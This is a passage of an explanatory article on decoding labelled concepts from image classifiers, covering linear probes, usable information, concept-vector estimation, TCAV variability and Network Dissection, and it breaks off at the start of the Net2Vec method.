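# Decoding labelled concepts from image-classification networks

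## What it means to decode a concept from a network

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the image in a series of steps called layers. Engineers train such a network on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it outputs the right class more often. A network trained to tell zebras from tigers is given no labels for stripes, legs or grass, yet its layers may carry information about all of them. Decoding a concept means testing for that information. To decode stripes, researchers label a set of images by whether they show stripes, then check whether a small separate classifier can predict the label from the numbers the layers produce for each image.

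### One image through a convolutional network

ResNet-50, a typical image-classification network, has fifty layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained it on 1.28 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all.

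The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels across all three colours, for a total of 147. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes, the filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern and small or negative where it does not. The sums from one filter form a two-dimensional map called a channel. The numbers that a layer outputs for an image are called the layer's activations.

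These first filters move two pixels at a time, so the maps are smaller than the image. For an input i pixels wide, a border of p zeros on each side, a filter k pixels wide and a step of s pixels, the map is (i + 2p − k)/s + 1 pixels wide, with the fraction rounded down. With a border of three zeros, the first layer outputs 64 maps of 112 by 112, or about 803,000 activations.

The network then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Next, pooling shrinks the maps. ResNet-50 slides a 3-by-3 window over each map and keeps only the largest number at each position, which leaves maps of 56 by 56.

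Later layers repeat the procedure on the maps instead of the pixels. Their filters span all the channels of the previous layer, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) shows that in another network, GoogLeNet, first-layer filters detect edges and similar patterns, while a layer near the middle responds to such things as a cat's facial features. ResNet-50's maps become smaller and more numerous with depth, from 256 maps of 56 by 56 to 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. In ResNet-50, He and colleagues also grouped the layers into blocks and added shortcuts, so that each block adds its input to its result before passing it on.

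At the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps to one number. The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of those numbers, one per class, and a function called softmax converts the sums into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

### Concepts, probes and decodability

In this field, a concept is a property of an image or image region that people can name and label, such as "striped", "wheel" or "street". ImageNet's classes are concepts too, but the interesting cases are mostly concepts the network never received labels for.

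The standard tool for decoding a concept is the probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and predicts a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the simplest useful version. If h is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes the weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a probability. Training finds the weights w and the offset b that give the correct labels the highest probability. This problem is convex, which means that any local optimum is also a global one, so the result depends almost entirely on the activations and the labels.

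Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the network's own classes, but they pointed out that any other set of labels would work, and that placing probes throughout a network amounts to asking, "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked this about shape, texture and colour. They generated images in which the three varied independently, trained a network to classify the images by one of them, and then fitted linear probes for the other two. By their definition, a network represents a feature if a decoder can extract it from the activations. The features irrelevant to the network's task were harder to decode after training than before, but the probes still predicted them better than chance.

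The network's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. Neural networks learn by sending an error signal backwards through the layers and adjusting the weights along the way. If the probe's errors travelled back into the network, they would push its weights towards making stripes easier to read, and a good score would no longer show how well stripes could be read from the original network. Alain and Bengio therefore block the signal where the probe meets the layer. Their diagrams mark this point with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction.

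Decodability is how well a probe of a stated kind predicts a concept from a layer, on images that the probe did not see in training. Testing on unseen images matters because a linear probe on ResNet-50's first layer would have some 800,000 weights for a single concept, enough to memorise the labels of a modest image collection. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with so much freedom could fit even random labels, which would make its score meaningless. The kind of probe also matters. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes decodability as a matter of degree, since extracting the same information may take more or less data and a simpler or more complex decoder.

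### Why later layers can be easier to read

A puzzle about information led Alain and Bengio to probes. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a program computes Y from X, and then Z from Y alone. By the data processing inequality, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), which means that Z contains no more information about X than Y does.

In a neural network such as ResNet-50, each block receives only the output of the block before it, so information about the photograph or its label can never increase from one block to the next. In Alain and Bengio's example of a lion detector, the answer to "lion or no lion?" carries at most one bit of information, and any part of that bit that reaches the last layer must have been in the pixels. Yet their probes predicted the class more accurately at deeper layers.

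Their explanation depends on the difference between having information and being able to use it. They print a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, which is raw computer data written as digits and letters. They say the dump contains more information than the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person facing the lion.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a quantity. Their leading example is encryption. With unlimited computing time, anyone could recover a plain text from its encrypted version, so both have exactly the same mutual information with any label one might want to predict. Every realistic reader does far better with the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, which could be the set of all linear probes. For a concept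 label Y and activations h the definition is:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the average surprise of the best predictor in V given the activations h. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct label, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and large when it is close to 0. H_V(Y | nothing) is the same average for the best predictor with no input, which can use only how common the concept is. The difference is the number of bits of information about the label that predictors in V can extract from the activations. It cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero.

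For example, suppose half the images are striped. Without any input, the best predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the average surprise is 1 bit. Suppose also that the best linear probe on an early layer gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every image, and the best one on a late layer gives it 0.9. The average surprise is then 0.74 bits for the early layer and 0.15 bits for the late one, so the usable information rises from 0.26 to 0.85 bits. The data processing inequality still holds because it applies to unlimited predictors, and an unlimited predictor could extract at least 0.85 bits from the early layer too.

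Measuring V-usable information is not much harder than training a probe. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that it takes only two models, one that is given the input and one that is not. A finite set of images gives only an estimate, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on its error that shrinks with more examples and grows with the complexity of the model family V.

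If V contains every possible function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information and can no longer tell layers apart. *Conditional probing* (2021), which applies the measure to probes, points out that two representations are then equally useful if a reversible mapping connects them. Xu and colleagues describe computation as "creating" usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead says that a transformation only makes existing information more usable, which seems a less confusing description of the same arithmetic. The idea is still being developed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim that deterministic processing cannot increase information as one of three apparent paradoxes, and also resolves it by limiting the observer's computing power.

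Probes might instead improve with depth because pooling and ReLU discard detail that makes the class harder to read. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether this loss of detail is necessary by building a network that discards nothing before its final classification step. Each block splits the activations into two halves, a and b. It keeps b and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. Because b is unchanged, one can recompute F(b) and subtract it to recover a. Instead of pooling, the network shrinks its maps by moving neighbouring values into separate channels. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran the network backwards, they recovered ImageNet images with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

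The reversible network misclassified 26.7 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, against 24.7 per cent for a ResNet-50 of similar size, and a much larger variant matched the ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers at successive depths, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth, much as it did in an ordinary ResNet, even though every layer still contained the whole image. They averaged each feature map to a single number before fitting the classifiers, which loses information, but the averaging is best seen as part of the simple decoder rather than the network. The network therefore made the class easier for that decoder to extract without discarding any detail, though discarding detail may still help in ordinary networks.

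Ordinary networks seem to lose a good deal of information about their input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, a linear decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer, but only between 10 and 40 per cent at the last layer in seven of the nine networks. These figures also depend on the decoder, and wider decoders recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck.

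Mutual information would be a poor replacement for such measures. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or a constant, regardless of what the network has learned. ReLU networks behave slightly differently, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), but present other difficulties.

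### Present, readable and used

Saying that a network "represents" stripes can mean several things. It can mean that some procedure, however laborious, could recover information about stripes from the network. It can also mean that a specified kind of probe can read this information, or that the network uses it, so that changing the information changes the output. The first claim is very weak, since it is also true of the raw pixels for nearly any visible concept, so studies of concept decoding have to establish more than that.

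A high score on unseen images shows that the kind of probe used can read the concept from the layer tested. A low score is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, observes that the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Spiridonov and colleagues describe one camp that wants minimal probes, so that a good score can be credited to the network, and another that wants the most powerful probe available, so as not to underestimate what information is there.

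A probe learns whatever separates the labelled images, which may not be the concept the label names. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that linear probes on vision models can predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from greyscale images. These images contain no colour to detect, and the signal the probes use is related to the object's identity but not fully determined by it.

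A probe may decode a concept from a layer even if no later step uses it, because the layer can contain information left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in a vision model trained to count objects. A probe read the count from certain activations with about 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer.

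## From labelled images to a trained probe

Training a linear probe produces a test score and a concept vector. The vector is the probe's weights, which give the direction in activation space that the procedure assigns to the concept. The score and the vector both depend on the researcher's choice of images, layer and fitting method, but the vector is much more sensitive to these choices than the score is.

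### Sources of labels

Most studies take their labels from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues put together in 2017 for testing network representations. According to Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, it combines four older datasets. ADE20k and Pascal provide objects and their parts, OpenSurfaces provides materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset provides textures. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, count more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories:

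| Category | Concepts | Example | Most detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | car | pixels |
| Scenes | 468 | street | whole image |
| Parts | 234 | wheel | pixels |
| Textures | 47 | striped | whole image |
| Materials | 32 | wood | pixels |
| Colours | 11 | red | pixels |

The counts add up to 1,376, so some concepts must belong to more than one category. A pixel-level label marks the exact region a concept occupies, while an image-level label records only that the concept applies to the picture. Fong and Vedaldi had pixel labels for 682 of the 1,189 concepts they studied. Researchers can use pixel labels to leave out objects too small to matter, or to train probes that predict where a concept lies. An ordinary probe needs only one yes-or-no label per image.

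Attribute labels describe finer differences within one kind of thing. The usual example is CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that one well-known method, the concept bottleneck model, uses the 112 attributes that are predominantly present in at least ten species. Since every photograph shows a bird, a probe for an attribute cannot succeed just by detecting birds. It could still succeed by recognising the species, because attributes correlate with species.

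Synthetic images avoid this problem, because the researcher decides which properties occur together. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, for example, shape, texture and colour varied independently. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with a label for every part. They created ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings, and chose the other parts at random. They could then swap the defining part for a random one and leave the rest of the bird unchanged, which is almost impossible with photographs. They also added artificial concepts to medical images, for example by printing a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. They trained their networks on these artificial or altered images, so their results may not fully apply to networks trained on ordinary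 photographs.

### Images, layer and test

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, followed a fairly typical procedure. They took the 148 object concepts from Broden that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1 per cent of the image area. For each concept, they trained a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each. The probe's inputs came from a layer near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because information about objects tends to be concentrated there. That layer produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, or 100,352 numbers per image.

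Using equal numbers of images with and without the concept matters because most concepts are rare. Dogs appear in 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's images, so a probe that always predicted "no dog" would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. With balanced sets, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Fong and Vedaldi instead keep all the images but draw from the two groups with equal probability during training, and measure accuracy on a balanced set. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 50 per cent is chance level, however rare the concept is.

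Researchers who adjust settings, such as a penalty on large weights, need a third group of images, called the validation set, for comparing them. Otherwise they would choose settings that happen to suit the test images. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 per cent of their images for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for the final test.

Studies differ in where they get the images without the concept, called negatives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used images that Broden's labels mark as lacking the concept. Many others use random images from the network's training set, following TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Random images are plentiful and need no labels, but a few may contain the concept. Kim and colleagues also suggested using images of a contrasting concept.

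The choice of negative images affects what the probe has to learn. If the negatives for "striped" are random photographs, the probe may partly learn to tell textures from ordinary scenes. With dotted and zigzagged textures as negatives, it has to rely on something closer to the stripes themselves.

### Three ways to fit the probe

The logistic-regression probe turns the activations h into a probability that the concept is present:

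p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise

L = −(average of log p over images with the concept) − (average of log(1 − p) over images without it)

Apart from the base of the logarithm, both terms are averages of the surprise that Xu and colleagues use to define usable information.

The linear support-vector machine, or SVM, uses the same weighted sum but a different loss. With t = +1 for images with the concept and t = −1 for the others, an image contributes

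max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b))

An SVM's loss on an image is zero once the image lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Training adds a penalty on the size of the weight vector w. If a boundary can separate the images without error and the penalty is weak enough, the SVM chooses the separating boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest image. The original TCAV software uses an SVM by default.

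The simplest method needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the images with the concept to get μ⁺, average the others to get μ⁻, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference-of-means vector becomes a classifier once it has a threshold for v·h. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got the highest accuracy by placing the threshold halfway between the two averages, at ½(μ⁺·v + μ⁻·v). This classifier averaged 80.4 per cent test accuracy across their concepts, compared with 82.9 per cent for logistic regression. The difference of means did well with few training images but, unlike logistic regression, hardly improved with more.

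### Why a perfect training score means nothing

On the training images, logistic regression reached 100 per cent accuracy for all 148 concepts. This is due more to geometry than to anything ResNet-50 has learned.

In a plane, a straight line can produce any two-way labelling of three points, unless the points all lie on one line. This is not always possible with four points, since no straight line separates the two labels when the corners of a square are labelled alternately. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in d dimensions a flat boundary can produce any two-way labelling of d + 1 points, provided that the points do not all lie on one such boundary.

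The same fact follows from counting equations. Suppose the probe has to output exactly +1 for every image with the concept and −1 for every image without it. Then each image i gives one equation, w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ. With 100 images, there are 100 equations in 100,353 unknowns (100,352 weights and the offset). Barring unusual coincidences among the activations, a solution exists for any labels, so the probe could get a perfect training score even if the labels were assigned at random.

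There are also infinitely many solutions. Let w be a solution, and let u be any vector perpendicular to the activations of all 100 training images. Then (w + u)·h equals w·h for each of those images, so w + u fits the training set equally well. There are at least 100,252 independent directions to choose u from. Adding such a vector can point the probe in a very different direction and change its answers on new images without changing the training score.

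Alain and Bengio valued linear probes partly because their training problem is convex, which normally makes the result independent of the training procedure. Logistic regression loses this independence when the training images are perfectly separable. Once every image is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling the weights and the offset lowers the loss further. An image with w·h + b = 2, for example, has a probability of 0.88, and doubling raises it to 0.98. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, and the weights grow for as long as training continues.

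The direction the weights take depends on the optimiser. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps, moves towards the widest-margin direction, the one an SVM finds. They found that Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, produces noticeably different vectors. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution finite, but the vector then depends on the strength of the penalty.

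On the test images, by contrast, the average accuracy is 82.9 per cent, far above chance. The layer must therefore carry information that correlates with these concepts in new images, though that information may only be about a related cue, such as road for "car".

### Pooling over positions

The probes described so far flatten a layer's output into one long list, with a separate weight for every channel at every position. This is wasteful in a convolutional network. Each filter slides over the whole image, so a horse's head on the left produces roughly the same activations as one on the right, but at a different place in the maps. A flattened probe has to learn the two cases separately, from just 50 images of horses.

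Pooling removes the difference by averaging each map to a single number before the probe sees it. Fong and Vedaldi train their image-level probes in this way. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that adding up the maps amounts to forcing a probe to use the same weight at every position. If channel c has activation z at position p, and its weight is α everywhere, then

Σ_c Σ_p α_c z_c,p = Σ_c α_c (Σ_p z_c,p)

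The bracket on the right is the sum of one map, and averaging instead only rescales it. For ResNet-50, using a single number per map reduces the probe's weights from 100,352 to 2,048.

Pooled probes had 49 times fewer weights than flattened probes, but their test accuracy was slightly higher, rising from 82.9 to 84.8 per cent for logistic regression and from 80.4 to 82.3 per cent for the difference of means. Flattened probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky in the corners suggests an outdoor photograph. Pooled probes did this much less often, and mirroring an image from left to right also affected them less.

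Perfect separation remains a problem after pooling, because 2,048 dimensions are still far more than are needed to separate 100 images. Pooling does limit the solutions to those that treat all positions alike, which suits most objects and textures. But a small object that affects one of the 49 positions changes the average by only a forty-ninth of its effect there. Taking the largest value in each map would preserve that effect, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect this to help with objects of varying size, but they did not test it.

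### Reading a concept and encoding it

The weights of a good probe don't always describe how the network stores the concept. A channel can have a large weight without responding to the concept. A layer with only two channels is enough to show why.

Suppose that channel 1 responds to stripes but also to the contrast of the image, and that channel 2 responds to contrast alone. For a probe that is looking for stripes, contrast is noise. Four images might produce the following activations:

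| Image | Stripes | Contrast | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Channel 1 alone cannot identify the striped images, because image D has no stripes but a higher value than image A. Subtracting channel 2 removes the contrast and leaves the stripes, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). An SVM would also find this direction, because it has the widest margin. But adding stripes to an image changes only channel 1, so the direction that encodes the concept is (1, 0). The weight of −1 on channel 2 serves only to cancel the noise from contrast.

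The striped images average (2.5, 1.5) and the others average (1.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly the encoding direction. However, a classifier that uses this direction, with its threshold at the midpoint between the means, gets only two of the four images right, which is chance level.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe the general case with a model from earlier work. The activations are h = αs + βd, where s is the direction that encodes the concept, α is how strongly the concept is present, d is the direction of the noise (or "distractor") and β is its amount. A good reader w is perpendicular to d and satisfies w·s = 1, so that w·h = α. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). One can also get from the reader to the encoding direction. If z =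 w·h is the reader's output for each image, then

s = cov(h, z) / var(z)

Each channel's entry measures how much that channel changes when the reader's output changes by one unit. For the four images, the entries are 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, as they should be.

Pahde and colleagues brought this distinction, which comes from brain-imaging research, to concept vectors. They count anything unrelated to the concept label as a distractor, including other concepts. They also point out that differences in scale between channels can cause divergence. If the values of the concept's channel become a thousand times larger, the difference of means in that channel also grows a thousandfold, but a logistic-regression probe needs only a thousandth of the weight there to produce the same output. The probe's vector then turns away from the channel that carries the concept. Rescaling the channels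 beforehand reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers often skip this step.

To test the idea in real networks, they took pairs of images that differed only in the concept and used the difference in activations as the true encoding direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each concept vector (1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM vector was, even though the SVM better separated images with the concept from images without it. This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the average of many pairwise differences is itself a difference of means. But it does show that a better classifier can give a worse estimate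 of what changes when the concept is added.

So the right vector depends on what it is used for. Detecting whether a concept is present requires the reading direction, and Pahde and colleagues agree that a trained classifier may be the better choice for this. To test how the network's output responds to the concept, researchers should change the activations along the encoding direction.

In the two-channel layer, an experimenter who steps along the reader, (1, −1), can reach the wrong conclusion about the effect of stripes. If the next layer computes channel 1 plus channel 2, adding stripes raises the result, but the step leaves it unchanged, so the experimenter would conclude that stripes have no effect. If the next layer computes the negative of channel 2, the step raises the result even though stripes don't affect it.

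Pahde and colleagues produced the second kind of error in a two-dimensional simulation. The classifier was insensitive to the concept by design, but the SVM vector showed a positive or negative effect depending on the angle of the noise. They found the opposite error in their FunnyBirds networks, which could recognise a class only by its defining part. The difference-of-means vectors showed a consistent effect in all three architectures they tried, but the classifier-based vectors understated it in two.

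The gap between the two directions is not always large, though. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high similarity between logistic-regression and difference-of-means vectors trained on the same images. A result in Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, helps to explain how this can happen. They consider ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. Its solution has the form

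w = (C + λI)⁻¹ m

Here C records how the channels vary together, I is the identity matrix, and m is proportional to the difference of means when the two groups are equal in size. The inverse of C cancels shared noise. As λ grows, it outweighs C, and w approaches the difference of means.

In the four-image example, with each channel's average subtracted first, λ = 0 gives the reader (1, −1), λ = 2.25 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives almost exactly (1, 0). Changing λ alone can therefore move a probe from reading to encoding. Training on few images may have a similar effect, since a probe can cancel noise only if it has enough examples to learn which channels share it.

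### How the choice of images changes the vector

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much a concept vector depends on the dataset. For one network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they trained probes for the same 32 concepts on two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of probes worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0 per cent on ADE20k and 88.1 per cent on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock", so the two rock vectors were nearly perpendicular.

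Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the low similarity comes from differences between the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. It probably also arises because perpendicular directions can be added to a vector without changing its training score. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of the same collection would help separate the two causes. Either way, the low similarity means that a probe with a high score can be just one of many good vectors for its concept, not that the network represents rocks in two unrelated ways.

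Other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues matched individual channels to the concepts they respond to, 60 of 123 channels received very different names with the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. When they explained the network's predictions as weighted sums of concepts, "dog" was important for recognising a cornfield with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training images, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

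Even within one dataset, the vector changes with the random images used as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept images fixed and repeatedly drew new sets of N random images. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. For penalised logistic regression, they proved under mild conditions that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N as N grows. They derived similar results for SVMs and the difference of means. In experiments with between 10 and 300 negatives, the variance of the vectors for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 closely followed the predicted curve. For a given amount of computing time, the difference of means was the most stable method.

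More negatives cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the difference-of-means vector as

Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of images with and without the concept, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ describe how much the activations vary within each group. If both groups vary equally, 50 images of each give a total of 0.04Σ. Raising the negatives to 5,000 lowers it only to about 0.02Σ, because the 50 concept images now account for nearly all of it. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N applies to the part that comes from the negatives, which is the part that researchers can reduce cheaply.

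A stable vector also does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's score for that class. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of this share stopped falling after a while, even as the vector became more stable. They attribute this to images for which the step has almost no effect. Because the TCAV score depends only on whether the class score rises or falls, it can shift when a tiny change in the vector turns a slight increase into a slight decrease.

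For a reliable TCAV score, they therefore recommend splitting the available negatives into several sets, training a vector on each and averaging the scores. Averaging over s independent sets divides the variance of the score by s. Putting all the negatives into one large set is better when the goal is a reliable vector.

Neither strategy helps if the negatives are poorly chosen. On average, the difference-of-means vector is the mean activation for the concept minus the mean activation for the negatives, so using a different kind of negative shifts the vector no matter how many images one collects. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice "rather arbitrary" and show that someone could exploit it. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, they manipulated the concept vector to raise or lower the TCAV scores of selected classes. They did this directly in activation space as a worst case,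 so it remains unclear how easily someone could produce the same effect by selecting real images.

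## Whether a concept sits in one channel or many

A probe gives a weight to every channel of a layer, but its score does not show whether it relies almost entirely on one channel or on hundreds. Two methods test this directly. Network Dissection compares each channel with a list of concepts. Net2Vec learns a combination of channels for each concept and compares it with the best single channel. Researchers first applied both mainly to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Some of AlexNet's channels match a concept much more closely than random mixtures of channels do, but for most concepts a learned combination matches better than any single channel.

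### Scoring one channel against one concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat the places where a channel is most active as an outline of a concept, and measure how accurate the outline is. This requires no training. For each channel k, the steps are:

1. Run all of Broden's images through the network and collect the channel's activations at every position of its map.
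2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's label mask, using interpolation to fill in the values between the original positions.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k.
5. Compare the marked region with the labelled region of every concept.
6. Name the channel after the concept that matches best, provided that the match is good enough.

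The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so identical regions score 1. Suppose a channel is active in 20 cells of an image and the label "dog" covers 30 cells, including 10 of those 20. Together they cover 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 cells, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues calculate one score for the whole collection. If M_k is the region where channel k is active and L_c is the region labelled with concept c, then

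IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

where both sums run over the images. If a second image contains a dog of 60 cells and the channel stays inactive, the score falls to 10/(40 + 60) = 0.1. Images without any labels in the concept's category don't count, because an image that nobody has labelled for materials can't show whether a channel detects wood.

A channel counts as a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is less lenient than it seems, because the 0.5 per cent threshold makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the total image area and the channel is active in 0.5 per cent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors,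 which are the different concepts assigned to at least one channel, so five dog channels count once.

To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per channel, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They included only channels that people had already described. At conv5, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the descriptions written by people. At conv1, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic names come only from Broden's list of labels, which has few words for the simple patterns that early channels respond to. One conv4 channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically named "crosswalk".

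The names also depend on which images Broden happens to contain, as Ramaswamy and colleagues showed by swapping one labelled collection for another.

### Replacing channels with random mixtures

If a layer separates dogs from everything else in many directions, a random combination of channels might detect some concept as well as a single channel named "dog" detects dogs. Bau and colleagues took this as the default assumption because earlier research had found no difference in interpretability between individual channels and random combinations of them.

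They tested the assumption by rotating the space of activations. At each position of the map, AlexNet's conv5 layer outputs 256 numbers, one per channel. Multiplying this list by a rotation matrix Q gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation preserves lengths and angles and is easy to undo, so no information is lost.

With only two channels, one for dogs (d) and one for cars (c), a rotation by 45 degrees could produce the new channels

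A = (c + d)/√2 and B = (c − d)/√2

Channel A responds to both dogs and cars, so neither name fits it well. Channel B is high for cars and negative for dogs. A linear probe can still recover the dog channel exactly, as (A − B)/√2. In general, rotating a probe's weights along with the activations leaves its output unchanged, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. A rotation therefore can't change how well linear probes decode concepts, only how well individual channels match them.

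Bau and colleagues randomly rotated conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the number fell as they increased the rotation. They concluded that training had aligned some concepts with individual channels. If concepts were no more likely to align with channels than with other directions, the rotated layer should have had about as many detectors as the original, though for different concepts.

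Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which started with more. To check whether a network could still learn from rotated activations, they froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. Alignment with channels therefore makes almost no difference to how well the later layers can learn the task.

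Zhou and colleagues also compared the best original channel for each concept with the best rotated one. For most concepts, the original channel had a higher IoU and more convincing example images. For heads, the images that most activated one rotated channel looked just as consistent, but that channel's IoU over the whole collection was lower. Looking only at a channel's strongest examples can therefore make it seem more specific than it is.

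The rotation test is a rather weak comparison because it sets channels against random directions, which leaves open whether a carefully chosen direction would detect dogs better than the dog channel does. Bau and colleagues themselves expected that a concept would often align with a combination of several channels.

### Learning a combination of channels

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec finds such a direction for each concept. They begin by noting that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts the network may need. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 channels and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so if the layer encodes most of them, some must share channels.

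For concepts with pixel labels, Net2Vec predicts the region that a concept occupies. At each position of the map, it computes

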